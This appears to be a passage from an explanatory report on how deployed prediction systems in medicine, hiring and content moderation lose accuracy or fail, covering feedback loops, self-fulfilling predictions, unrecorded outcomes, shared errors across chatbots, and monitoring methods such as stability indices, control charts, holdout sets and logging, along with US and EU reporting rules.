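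A drop in the base rate can also halve the PPV, but sensitivity helps to distinguish it from successful treatment. If another 200 patients in the first example deteriorate without an alert, successful treatment lowers sensitivity from 60% to 43%, because it prevents cases only among flagged patients. If the illness becomes rarer for everyone, sensitivity stays about the same.

A feedback loop is an unlikely explanation for the largest drop in the positive predictive value (PPV) of the VA's score. Between the December 2018 and December 2019 scores, sensitivity rose from 47% to 50%, and the rate of hospitalization or death fell by about 15% among veterans on the high-risk list and by about 24% among the rest. If good care for veterans on the list had caused the drop in PPV, their rate should have fallen more than the rate among the rest.

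Kopanitsa's four systems are harder to judge. Their calibration slopes fell below 1, and two of the systems probably came to overestimate risk on average. Missing inputs could produce this pattern, but part of the apparent decay may instead reflect effective treatment of the patients with the highest scores.

### What simulations and reviews add

*Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (Vaid et al., 2023) estimates how much damage such loops could do by simulating the use of models on 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. The simulations varied how often clinicians followed the predictions and how well the treatment worked. With sensitivity held at 90%, a model that predicted death lost 9% to 39% of specificity after one retraining.

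One model can also distort the data used to build another. In a simulated hospital, a mortality model lost 8% to 15% of specificity when it was built after a model for acute kidney injury was already in use, because preventing kidney damage also prevents some deaths. When the two models ran at the same time, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

These ranges are wide because they depend heavily on whether staff follow the alerts and whether the treatment works, which hospitals rarely know in advance. The simulation shows that retraining can do harm, but not how often it does so in real hospitals. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Girish Nadkarni, one of the researchers, says the findings should lead people to view predictive models as tools that need regular maintenance, not as unreliable.

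Developers have already faced this problem outside simulations. Scottish general practitioners could see version 3 of SPARRA, which scores patients' risk of emergency admission, while a team was preparing version 4. According to *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, the doctors might already have intervened for patients with high scores. A new model trained on those patients' records could underestimate their risk. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* warns that such updates may remove useful signals, and says that researchers still need better ways to distinguish drift from the effects of a successful tool.

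### Predictions that make themselves true

If staff withhold treatment from patients whom a model predicts will do poorly, a feedback loop can make the model look better while it harms patients. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that a high predicted risk of death can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, which can then cause the predicted death.

Balcarcel and colleagues describe how retraining could make this worse. In their hypothetical example, a model predicts that a patient with severe lung failure and a previous stem-cell transplant has a 9% chance of survival. The hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance. The patient goes without it and dies, as do others like them. The retrained model then puts such patients' chance of survival at zero, and nobody finds out whether improvements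 in ECMO would have saved them.

The usual accuracy measures may not reveal the harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a simplified setting. In its hypothetical example, a hospital wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer, so it reserves the treatment for those predicted to live longest. The model predicts survival from the tumour's growth rate, so patients with fast-growing tumours lose the treatment even though their tumours respond better to it.

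Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 70 of the first group and 50 of the second survive for six months. Without it, 70 of the first group would still survive, but only 30 of the second. Under the new policy, 20 fewer patients survive for six months, yet the model's AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.70 because the two groups' survival rates are now further apart.

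Conversely, an alert that helps patients can lower the AUROC. In the same simplified setting, if a hospital used to treat nobody and now treats only high-risk patients, a drop in the AUROC is a sign that the treatment works. The proof assumes that the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one and that the model sorts patients into just two groups. Real hospitals are more complicated, so a change in the AUROC after deployment is by itself weak evidence of whether patients are better off.

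### Outcomes that nobody records

Feedback loops distort the recorded outcomes, while selective labels leave some outcomes out of the records. Suppose a screening tool passes 100 of 1,000 applicants, the employer hires them all, and 60 do well. The tool's PPV is 60%. The employer's records would be the same whether 90 or 400 of the 900 rejected applicants would also have done well. In the first case the tool found 40% of the good candidates, and in the second it found only 13%.

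Retraining a hiring tool on the people hired does not help much. If the tool rejects everyone with a career break, the new training data will include nobody with one. Managers eventually notice a bad hire but almost never find out about a good applicant the tool rejected, so the employer has a reason to make the tool stricter and no comparable reason to loosen it.

Content moderation has a milder form of the problem because a removed post still exists, and the company can have someone judge it later, as Meta does for its precision figures. But unless a company pays for these checks, it learns about wrongful removals mainly from the few users who appeal. If it retrained its software as though every removal that nobody appealed was correct, harmless posts would become examples of what to remove.

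Hospitals lose different information. They see what happens to the patients they treat, but not what would have happened without treatment.

Hospitals often can't solve this problem by judging a model only on untreated patients. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025) explain in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* that hospitals often use a strict threshold to decide who gets an intervention, which leaves no untreated patients above it. Including treated patients brings back the distortion, which can affect some models more than others. If a treatment prevents the outcome, a model looks worse when it gives the highest scores to the patients the treatment helps most. A hospital that compares two models on such data could therefore choose the less accurate one.

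### How much human review corrects

A reviewer could in principle make up for any of these faults. Obermeyer and colleagues could measure how much primary care doctors did so, because the hospital asked them to consider patients above the 55th percentile and gave them background information from the patients' records.

| How the hospital fills the places | Black patients enrolled |
|---|---|
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% |
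| As actually happened | 19.2% |
| Sickest first among patients with similar scores | 26.9% |

The doctors had extra information when they reviewed patients, but they made only about a tenth of the correction that was possible without changing the score, and even that could be due to chance. Most of the bias remained, though the doctors were not responsible for all of it because administrative rules also affected who could enrol.

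One explanation is automation bias, which Abdelqader and colleagues define as clinicians deferring to an algorithm even when their own judgment would have been correct. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026) warn in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* that comparing AI and clinicians working separately can miss this bias, which arises only when they work together. They also note that clinicians may change their routines until alerts no longer lead to action. The model would then be as accurate as before but no longer have any benefit.

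It is much less clear that reviewers get worse the longer they rely on software. The hospital data show that review was weak, but not that it weakened over time. A human moderator reportedly upheld Instagram's ban of a former London teacher, but one bad decision doesn't establish a trend. None of the cases includes a measurement of the same reviewers before and after they began to rely on AI. The clearest decline in human review, at YouTube and Facebook in 2020, happened because the companies sent reviewers home, not because the reviewers had become complacent.

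### Systems that fail on the same cases

Asking a second system can catch the first one's mistakes only if the two tend to make different mistakes. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, found that medical chatbots often make the same ones. They gave seven systems, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, 32 difficult cases from real patients, mostly in orthopaedics and with X-rays or other images. Doctors graded the answers against what had happened to each patient.

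Of the 224 answers, 47 passed, and all seven systems failed the same 11 cases. On one hip X-ray, all seven missed the same second fracture. On average, two systems had the same result, both passing or both failing, on 74.4% of cases, compared with the 66.8% expected if their failures had been independent.

That difference is real but modest. Given their individual failure rates, all seven systems would have failed together on about six of the 32 cases even if their failures were independent. Some cases are also harder than others, which would make doctors' mistakes overlap too, and the study did not test doctors for comparison. In 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases, most systems chose the same wrong option. This seems to be stronger evidence of shared blind spots, although Sharma and colleagues made agreement more likely by taking several of the wrong options from answers the systems gave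 without a list. They also selected cases they expected the systems to fail, so the results do not show how often chatbots fail ordinary patients.

Earlier research found the same tendency on a much larger scale. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) describes a study of nine commercial models for text, images and speech, covering 1.7 million data points from 2020 to 2022. In every setting, the models all succeeded or all failed more often than they would have if their errors were independent. When one model improved, the improvement mostly helped people whom other models already classified correctly. On 656 images of skin lesions, three models' outcomes matched more often than expected for darker skin but slightly less often than expected for lighter skin. Two dermatologists who judged the same images showed no such racial difference.

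For a job applicant, shared errors can matter more than the average error rate. Suppose each of ten employers uses a tool that wrongly rejects 30% of good applicants. If the errors are independent, all ten employers will reject only about one good applicant in 170,000. If they all use the same tool and it scores an applicant the same way each time, all ten will reject the same 30% of good applicants. Each employer's error rate is the same in both cases, so auditing one employer would not show whether the errors are shared.

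Whether this happens in hiring is unknown. The Stanford study used hiring only as an illustration and had no data on job applicants. Derek Mobley's claim of more than 100 rejections through Workday's platform fits this pattern, but also fits bad luck in a competitive market. Employers also set their own criteria, so their decisions should be less alike than those of ten copies of one tool.

### Where the three domains differ

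| | Medicine | Hiring | Moderation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens to people or posts the system passes over | Usually in the patient's record | Almost never known | A person can judge a removed post later |
| Time until the outcome is known | Hours to a year | Months or more, and only for people hired | As long as a review takes |
| What counts as correct | A diagnosis or event, under a chosen definition | Mostly managers' opinions | The company's own rules |
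| Reason to adapt to the system | Little for most patients | Strong for applicants | Strong for people evading the rules |

Medicine has the best records, which is probably why its failures are the best measured. The records become less useful for measuring failures once staff act on the predictions, because they then describe treated patients. They are almost no use when the advice goes to people at home, as with ChatGPT Health, because the company and doctors may not find out what the user did next.

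In hiring, by contrast, employers don't learn how well rejected applicants would have done the job. Feedback of the kind that halves an alert's PPV is less of a concern, because a résumé tool has little effect on how well a person does the job. An employer could get some of the missing information by interviewing a random sample of the people its tool rejects, but few employers have much reason to pay for that. Comparing pass rates by sex or race doesn't require this information, and the lawsuits and New York's audits mostly deal with those comparisons.

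In content moderation, a company can get new labels by paying reviewers, and users can appeal, but the standard for a correct decision is uncertain. Reviewers can disagree about a removal, and a removal that was correct under a company's old rules can be a mistake under its new ones. Medicine has a similar problem, since a sepsis model's measured accuracy depends on how sepsis is defined. But a new definition of sepsis doesn't change whether a patient dies, while the company alone decides which posts break its rules.

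Evasion is also a bigger problem in moderation. People who post abuse can quickly see which wording gets through, whereas applicants seldom find out why an employer rejected them, and patients have no reason to disguise sepsis.

### Whether one cause explains all the cases

Drift, the most obvious candidate for a common cause, explains only some of the failures. It accounts for those of the abuse classifiers and, through a lower base rate, for most of the fall in the PPV of the VA's score. It cannot explain the problems with Amazon's software or Epic's first sepsis label, which were faulty before anything had changed.

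Bad labels explain those two cases and the health-cost score, but not every failure. Classifiers lost accuracy on the German newspaper's comments even though professional moderators had supplied the labels. YouTube's wrongful removals rose in 2020 because the company acted on flags that reviewers used to check.

Performative prediction links more of the cases than either of these. The framework covers treatment that changes an outcome, which *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) calls outcome performativity, and people who change their behaviour to get a better result from a model. The same mathematics could therefore describe a successful sepsis alert, a letter written to please a screener and a respelled insult. However, Perdomo and colleagues assume that deploying the same model at different times produces the same data. This assumption excludes the effects of the pandemic, Clalit's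 new test kit and the release of ChatGPT, none of which was a response to a particular model. The framework also doesn't cover software that was already wrong when it was deployed.

Nearly all of these systems faced conditions in use that their tests had not covered. But the same must be true of any system that passes a good test and then fails, so this broader explanation does not help predict which system will fail next, or how.

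Lack of monitoring explains why some failures lasted so long, but not why they began. Clalit's monitoring detected the effect of its new test kit but did not prevent it, and ChatGPT Health already had its faults at launch.

Different repairs worked for different failures, which suggests that the failures did not share a single cause. A new label removed most of the bias from the health-cost score, but leaving out the inputs that had shifted did nothing for the VA's score. YouTube brought back reviewers because they were more precise than its software. Retraining on recent data is the standard response to declining accuracy, and it would probably help an abuse classifier that was not trained on the latest insults. But if a sepsis alert's PPV had fallen because staff were responding to the alerts and saving patients, retraining could switch off those alerts.

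## How the failures are detected

Operators have to find out whether a system has a fault and what kind it is, because different faults need different repairs. The table shows who noticed the problems in the earlier cases, what they noticed and how long it took.

| Case | Who noticed | Signal | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alerts at Michigan, 2020 | Nurses | Too many alerts | 3 to 4 weeks after the first COVID-19 patient |
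| Epic's sepsis model, version 1 | Researchers at a hospital that used it | Missed cases and false alarms in patients' records | Published about 3 years after release |
| The VA's risk score | Researchers, some of them at the VA | Fall in PPV | Published 6½ years after deployment |
| Kopanitsa's four systems | A researcher who followed them | Falling calibration slopes | Within 6 months of deployment |
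| Clalit's hospitalization model | Clalit's own monitoring | Changed laboratory values | A few months after the new test kit |
| ChatGPT Health | Outside researchers | Wrong answers to written cases | Tested within 4 days of launch, published after 7 weeks |
| Amazon's résumé software | Amazon's own specialists | Lower ratings for women | About a year after the project began; public 3 years later |
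| Workday's tools | A rejected applicant | More than 100 rejections | Lawsuit in 2023; no fault established |
| Tailored letters on Freelancer.com | Employers | Not known | Within a month of the writing tool's launch |
| YouTube and Facebook in 2020 | The companies | They had sent reviewers home | The same week |
| Meta's gap between Arabic and Hebrew | Users, then a commissioned review | Complaints, then error rates by language | Review published 16 months after the complaints |
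| Meta's account bans | Users, then journalists | Lost accounts | Months; total still unknown |
| The "No Kings" suspension | Meta's automated review | Not published | About an hour |

The times are only roughly comparable. Some start at deployment and others at the change that caused the failure, and researchers usually know about a problem well before they publish. Operators may also have fixed many faults without telling anyone, so their own monitoring probably detects a larger share of failures than the table shows.

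### Who finds the failures

Operators are best placed to notice a problem first because they have every score as soon as the software produces it. Clalit is the clearest example of routine monitoring that worked, but such monitoring seems unusual. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026) reviewed hospital deployments described between 2010 and 2025 and found that few papers mentioned any ongoing monitoring.

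Staff notice false alarms quickly but have little chance of noticing missed ones. BEACON, the intensive care model in Bern, had both problems. Clinicians complained that it raised many alarms just after patients arrived, and Noori and colleagues confirmed from the logs that 16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour. The hospital stopped sending those alarms to physicians. The more dangerous fault was that scores fell when laboratory results were out of date, and nobody at the bedside had reported it.

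Researchers produce the best measurements of these failures, but usually years late. By the end of March 2020, the VA had the outcomes for its December 2019 scores, which already showed the largest one-year fall in positive predictive value. Kolla and colleagues analyzed the data between January 2023 and December 2024 and published in August 2025. The VA may have noticed the fall earlier without saying so.

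Applicants and users see only what happened to them. A rejected applicant cannot tell bias from bad luck, and a banned user may be sure the ban was wrong but cannot tell how many others were wrongly banned. Journalists can collect such cases, but mostly do so when the harm is newsworthy. Courts can order disclosure, but nearly four years after Derek Mobley sued Workday, nobody outside the company has seen pass rates by age.

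### Missing inputs and shifted distributions

The fastest check doesn't require data on outcomes. Each time a model produces a score, the software can count the missing inputs and record how old the latest laboratory result is. A hospital could mark a score as unreliable if, say, the last lactate test was more than 12 hours old. This check would have exposed BEACON's problem but missed Clalit's, because the new test kit delivered its results on time and only the values had changed.

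To detect changed values, an operator has to compare distributions. Banks commonly do this with the population stability index (PSI), which measures how far today's customers differ from those on whom the bank built its credit model. du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, give the formula:

PSI = sum over all groups of (*P* − *q*) × ln(*P* ÷ *q*)

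Here *q* is a group's share of the original population and *P* is its share now. The groups can be ranges of an input, such as age, or of the score. By the usual rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and above 0.25 means a substantial change. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, sets the upper threshold at 0.2.

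The 2020 surge in sepsis alerts shows how lenient these thresholds can be. The calculation below groups patients at the 24 hospitals by whether they had an alert.

| | Three weeks before first COVID-19 case | Three weeks after | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an alert | 9.4% | 20.5% | 0.087 |
| Without an alert | 90.6% | 79.5% | 0.015 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.10 |

The surge led one hospital to pause its alerts, yet the index barely reaches the "small change" range. Dividing the scores into more groups would give an equal or higher value, but an operator relying on the rule of thumb might still have done nothing.

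The thresholds also don't account for sample size. With ten groups and only 100 new patients, chance alone would push the index above 0.1 about a third of the time. With 10,000 patients, it would rarely push the index above 0.002. Ordinary significance tests, by contrast, flag trivial changes as significant when samples are large. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, a test on 100,000 customers firmly rejects stability because the share of men has risen from 50% to 50.5%. They suggest also reporting the overlap between the two distributions, which is easier to interpret. For the sepsis alerts, the overlap is 89%.

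Some failures leave the index unchanged. The VA always flags about a tenth of its veterans, so a PSI calculated on their percentile scores would stay near zero even if the PPV fell. The index does not measure outcomes, so it can miss concept shift entirely. It also cannot distinguish a new kind of patient from a new way of measuring the same patients, so someone has to investigate, as Clalit did.

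Calculating a PSI for each input separately also misses changes in how inputs relate to each other. Age and blood pressure could each keep the same distribution while high blood pressure became less common in older patients and more common in younger ones. *dashi* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2026) presents free software that compares several inputs together across time periods. The software can also train models on each period's data and test them on the others to show whether a shift affects predictions, but this requires outcomes.

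### Alert volume and control charts

Counting alerts, rejections or removals takes no special data, and a change in these counts is the signal that staff are most likely to notice themselves. A control chart helps separate a real change from ordinary variation. It plots a number over time between two limits that mark its normal range, and the team investigates when the number crosses one of them. These charts come from manufacturing, and *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) explains how hospitals could apply them to prediction models.

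Suppose a ward normally gets 40 alerts a day. If the alerts are independent, the daily count has a standard deviation of about 6, and limits set three standard deviations from the average are roughly 21 and 59. If the average then rises to 50, only about one day in 11 will reach 60, so the chart will take about 11 days on average to raise an alarm.

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart detects a small, lasting change sooner. Each day, the team subtracts 45 from the number of alerts and adds the result to a running total, which is reset to zero if it falls below zero. At 40 alerts a day, the total keeps returning to zero. At 50, it grows by about five a day and passes a limit of 30 in roughly a week. Real counts vary with the season and the day of the week, so Feng and colleagues suggest charting the difference between the actual count and the expected one.

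Noori and colleagues used a CUSUM chart to track the gap between BEACON's AUROCs for men and women. In February 2026, the gap for circulatory failure reached 0.31 in one 18-day period, and the chart briefly crossed its warning limit. The alarm was probably false, because the pilot included only 64 women over 114 days, or about ten in each period, and an AUROC calculated from so few patients varies widely.

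A control chart cannot reveal a fault that was there from the start, because the team sets the chart's limits from the system's past results. Version 1 of Epic's sepsis model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases at Michigan before the pandemic, and a chart of its sensitivity could have stayed flat throughout. Alert counts can also stay almost level while the PPV halves, as they did in the invented hospital.

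Tracking how staff respond to alerts is another fast way to detect a possible failure. Amusa and colleagues describe an early-warning score at two Duke University hospitals that produced 175,357 alerts in 12 months. Nurses ignored 86% of them, and patients were no less likely to die or need intensive care than before. A hospital can calculate the share of ignored alerts every day without waiting for patient outcomes, but a high share does not show whether the fault lies in the model or in how the hospital uses it.

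### How many cases a check needs

Calibration and PPV are more informative because they compare predictions with outcomes, but that comparison requires enough cases and time for the outcomes to become known. Calibration is worth checking first because Kopanitsa found that it usually fails before the AUROC does.

Suppose a hospital uses a score with a PPV of 18.3% and wants to know if this falls to 14.3%, as the VA's did. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it happens. The number of flagged cases it needs in each of the two periods is about

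*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The two PPVs are *p*₁ and *p*₂, and 7.85 follows from the chosen risk and power. 7.85 × 0.272 ÷ 0.0016 is about 1,335, and a slightly more exact formula gives 1,338, which is rounded to 1,340 in the table. The table also covers a smaller and a larger fall in PPV. Its figures are based on the hospital flagging ten patients a day and waiting 90 days for each outcome.

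| New PPV | Flagged cases needed in each period | Days to collect the second period | Days until the last outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.3% | 300 | 30 | 120 |
| 14.3% | 1,340 | 134 | 224 |
| 16.3% | 5,610 | 561 | 651 |

The hospital would therefore need more than seven months to confirm a four-point fall. If it already knew the old PPV precisely, it would need only about 690 new cases, which would take ten weeks to collect. But for a group that made up a tenth of the flagged patients, collecting 1,340 cases would take more than three and a half years. This is a good reason for hospitals to pool their data when they check a model's accuracy for small groups.

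A calibration check can be faster because it also uses the patients whom the model did not flag. In December 2020, the VA's model predicted an average risk of 3.7%, but 2.97% of veterans had the outcome. Detecting a gap of that size takes about 4,900 patients. A hospital that scored 100 patients a day and flagged ten of them would reach that number in seven weeks. The VA's high-risk list contains about 550,000 veterans, so the VA could have measured the fall from a single week's scores once the 90 days were over.

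A team that tests more often still needs enough cases. If it ran a separate test at the 5% significance level every month, it would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing changed. A well-designed control chart avoids this because its limits are set for continuous use.

To shorten the wait for outcomes, Feng and colleagues suggest tracking an earlier outcome as a warning sign, such as five-day survival for a model that predicts 30-day survival. This makes sense if the team treats an alarm as a reason to investigate rather than as proof that the model is failing. It does not solve the problem that successful treatment makes a correct alert from the model look wrong.

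### Silent running and random review

Hospitals can get around that problem before launch by running a model silently. The software scores incoming patients, but their clinicians don't see the results, so the predictions cannot change the outcomes. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities* reports that an NHS trust did this with software that looks for signs of lung cancer, then reviewed the outputs and used the findings to choose the settings for clinical use. Silent running would also reveal a missing data feed or a badly chosen threshold before either could affect a patient.

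A silent run cannot measure how staff will use a model's scores, because nobody responds to them. *High Time for Pathology AI* makes this point about claims that software saves pathologists time. The results of a silent run are also harder to interpret if another model is already active. For example, if a hospital silently tests a new sepsis model while an old one is in use, the old model's alerts may prevent some of the cases that the new one predicts.

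Random review checks a sample of the cases that a system rejects or leaves alone. In the earlier hiring example, the employer could not tell whether 90 or 400 of the 900 rejected applicants would have done well. Suppose the employer interviews a random 50 of the 900. If five seem suitable, the estimate for all 900 is 90, with a 95% confidence interval of about 30 to 200. If 22 seem suitable, the estimate is about 400, with an interval of 270 to 530. Fifty interviews are therefore enough to tell the two situations apart. But they measure how well applicants interview, so the employer would have to hire some of the applicants to learn how well they work.

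Random review is less efficient when violations are rare. If 0.7% of posts are hateful, as in the random tweets from 2022, a sample of 1,000 will contain about seven. A company can do better by sampling some posts more heavily. For example, it could check 10% of the posts that scored just below its threshold and 1% of the rest, then count each violation in the first group as ten and each in the second as 100.

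### Withholding scores from a random few

After launch, the least biased way to measure a clinical model's accuracy is to withhold its output for a small random group of patients, called a holdout set. These patients receive ordinary care, so their outcomes show what happens without the model. A hospital can use those outcomes to check the model and to retrain it without mistaking patients helped by treatment for patients who were never at risk. Untreated patients who had a score can't replace the holdout set, because staff had reasons for not treating them.

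The objection is that doctors owe each patient the best available care, which includes a useful score. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) add in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* that patients who do not know they are in the hold-out group cannot agree to it and might reasonably expect a score. Asking for volunteers would respect patients' choice, but volunteers differ from other patients, so the retrained model might work badly for everyone else. Withholding the score from whole hospitals or districts would treat neighbours alike but make care depend on where people live.

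Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating*, reply that the alternatives to a holdout set can harm more people. Their example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. If the hospital retrains the model on all its patients, including women whom aspirin protected, the new scores will be too low. If it never retrains the model, the scores will slowly become less accurate. Either way, every later patient gets a worse score, whereas a holdout set limits the harm to the women in it.

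If the group is too small, the retrained model will be inaccurate, and if it is too large, many women will go without a useful score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the total cost of a well-sized holdout set grows in proportion to *N*^(2/3), where *N* is the number of patients. With eight times as many patients, the total cost would be four times as high, so the cost per patient would halve. If everyone's scores have a lasting error, the cost per patient does not shrink as the number of patients grows.

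This reply is convincing only when a missing score does little immediate harm. Chislett and colleagues see a case for withholding SPARRA, the Scottish score for emergency admissions, because doctors have a year to act and many other sources of information. They reject withholding Epic's sepsis score, because a delay of hours can kill. But their argument assumes that the score helps, which was doubtful for version 1 of Epic's model. MetroHealth's randomized trial tested this by withholding the model's alerts from some patients, which is easier to defend before a benefit is known.

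Hospitals unwilling to withhold alerts can compare patients just above and just below the alert threshold, as the study of Epic's Deterioration Index did. This measures the effect of an alert on borderline patients but not on those with the highest scores. Withholding the system's output raises a smaller ethical problem in hiring and moderation. An employer can hide the scores of a random tenth of applicants from recruiters, and a platform can have people review a random sample of flagged posts before the software removes them.

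### Logging and shared monitoring

All of these checks depend on records that many organizations do not keep. Noori and colleagues designed MedLog, the logging standard they used to examine BEACON, to supply those records. Each time a model runs, the software creates a record with nine fields: a header with times and identifiers, the model and its version, the user, the patient or other target, the inputs, any intermediate steps, the output, the eventual outcome, and feedback from users. A record of the version would have helped the researchers who could not tell which configuration of ChatGPT Health an earlier team had tested.

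The largest of the four pilots covered an Epic model that predicts which patients will miss appointments at Mount Sinai in New York. The pilot produced 2.9 million records in eight months. For evening appointments, the model predicted that 32% of patients would miss them, but 59% did. These appointments made up only 0.07% of the total, so the error would not have been visible in an overall accuracy figure. The logs also showed that the model's AUROC, normally about 0.65, fell by up to 0.08 during severe weather.

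The other pilots show why logs need careful interpretation. In Bern, staff ordered a lactate test in 74% of the four-hour periods after a BEACON alarm, compared with 60% of other periods. The alarms may have prompted the tests, or the doctors may have noticed the patients' decline themselves. In San Diego, a language model that extracted data for sepsis quality reports gave the same answer 95% of the time when run repeatedly on the same question, but this doesn't show how often the answers were correct. A pilot in Vietnam found that a tetanus model kept raising alerts while patients recovered, but the pilot had only 15 patients.

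Language models raise a further difficulty because a hospital may use one model for dozens of tasks. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes monitoring by capability, such as summarizing or translating, rather than by task. In its hypothetical example, a hospital uses a model in three tools that summarize hospital stays, consultations and discharge instructions. Each tool occasionally omits information, but too rarely for anyone to see a pattern. When the hospital combines the reports from all three, it finds that the omissions occur when the input is too long, and it fixes all the tools at once.

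The sample-size arithmetic supports this idea, because three equally busy tools supply three times as many cases, so a fault they share should become visible in about a third of the time. But if only one tool has got worse, including the other two makes the decline harder to detect. Kellogg and colleagues accept that very risky uses would still need their own monitoring. They also suggest that a second language model could screen the outputs, with people reviewing what it flags. That model would need testing too, because the seven chatbots failed the same 11 medical cases, which suggests that it might miss the errors it was meant to catch.

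### Recalls, incident reports and published error rates

Regulators and the public see much less than a hospital's logs contain. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found that manufacturers had recalled 43 of 903 AI devices authorized in the United States, or 4.8%. The median time from authorization to recall was 1.2 years, which probably understates how long faults last, because many of the devices were recent and could still be recalled later. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 5.8% of AI devices cleared up to July 2023 had a recall and 5.2% had a reported adverse event, both lower than the rates for comparable devices without AI.

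Low rates of reported adverse events are weak evidence that AI medical devices work well. A nurse can see that a pump has broken, but a patient whose risk score was too low seems to have deteriorated without warning. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined adverse-event reports about AI devices received by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Much of the information was missing, vague or misleading, and the reports had no place to record the most important risks, such as training data that didn't resemble the patients.

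Recalls seem to be related to weak testing. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, published in 2026, found that missing information on clinical performance studies was among the factors most strongly associated with a higher risk of recall. In the earlier study, only 13 of the 43 recalled devices had a reported clinical performance study. These associations don't show that weak testing causes recalls, because devices without reported studies may differ in other ways.

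Incident databases cover all three domains. Hoffmann reports that the AI Incident Database gained 279 incidents between the start of 2025 and her October report, though that number partly reflects press interest. The database is most useful as a list of known failures that an employer or hospital can check for in its own system.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish the number of complaints about their moderation decisions, the number of decisions they reversed, and indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated tools. The number of reversals has the same weakness as YouTube's in 2020, since it depends on who complains. The error rates could be much more useful, but companies have considerable freedom in how they calculate them. The largest platforms must also report accuracy separately for each official EU language. That could reveal a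 gap between Polish and Spanish, for example, but not the one between Arabic and Hebrew, since neither is an official EU language.

### What the law requires after deployment

In the United States, manufacturers must report to the FDA, generally within 30 days, any death or serious injury that their device may have contributed to and any malfunction that could cause such harm if it happened again. Hospitals also have reporting duties. These rules work only if someone suspects the device. They create no general duty to keep measuring a model's accuracy, although the FDA can require follow-up studies of particular devices. Congress has also excluded some decision-support software for clinicians from the definition of a medical device.

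On 18 August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on topics including monitoring after release. In November, the patient-safety organization ECRI said it would work with the agency to track how AI devices perform in hospitals. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI is still looking for hospitals to help develop the framework. Marcus Schabacker of ECRI advised buyers to decide in advance how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline. Michigan was able to pause its sepsis alerts within weeks because someone there had that authority.

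The EU's AI Act requires monitoring after deployment for systems it classes as high-risk, which include software that filters job applications. Providers must collect and analyze data on how a system performs throughout its life, and report serious incidents, usually within 15 days of learning of them. Employers and other users must monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If it appears to present a risk, they must stop using it and inform the provider. Providers of systems that continue to learn after release must also limit feedback loops.

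The EU AI Act's monitoring duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Until December 2027, the Act will not oblige an employer or its software vendor to check whether a résumé screener still works. The delay matters less for hospitals than for job applicants, because EU medical device law already requires manufacturers to monitor their products and report serious incidents.
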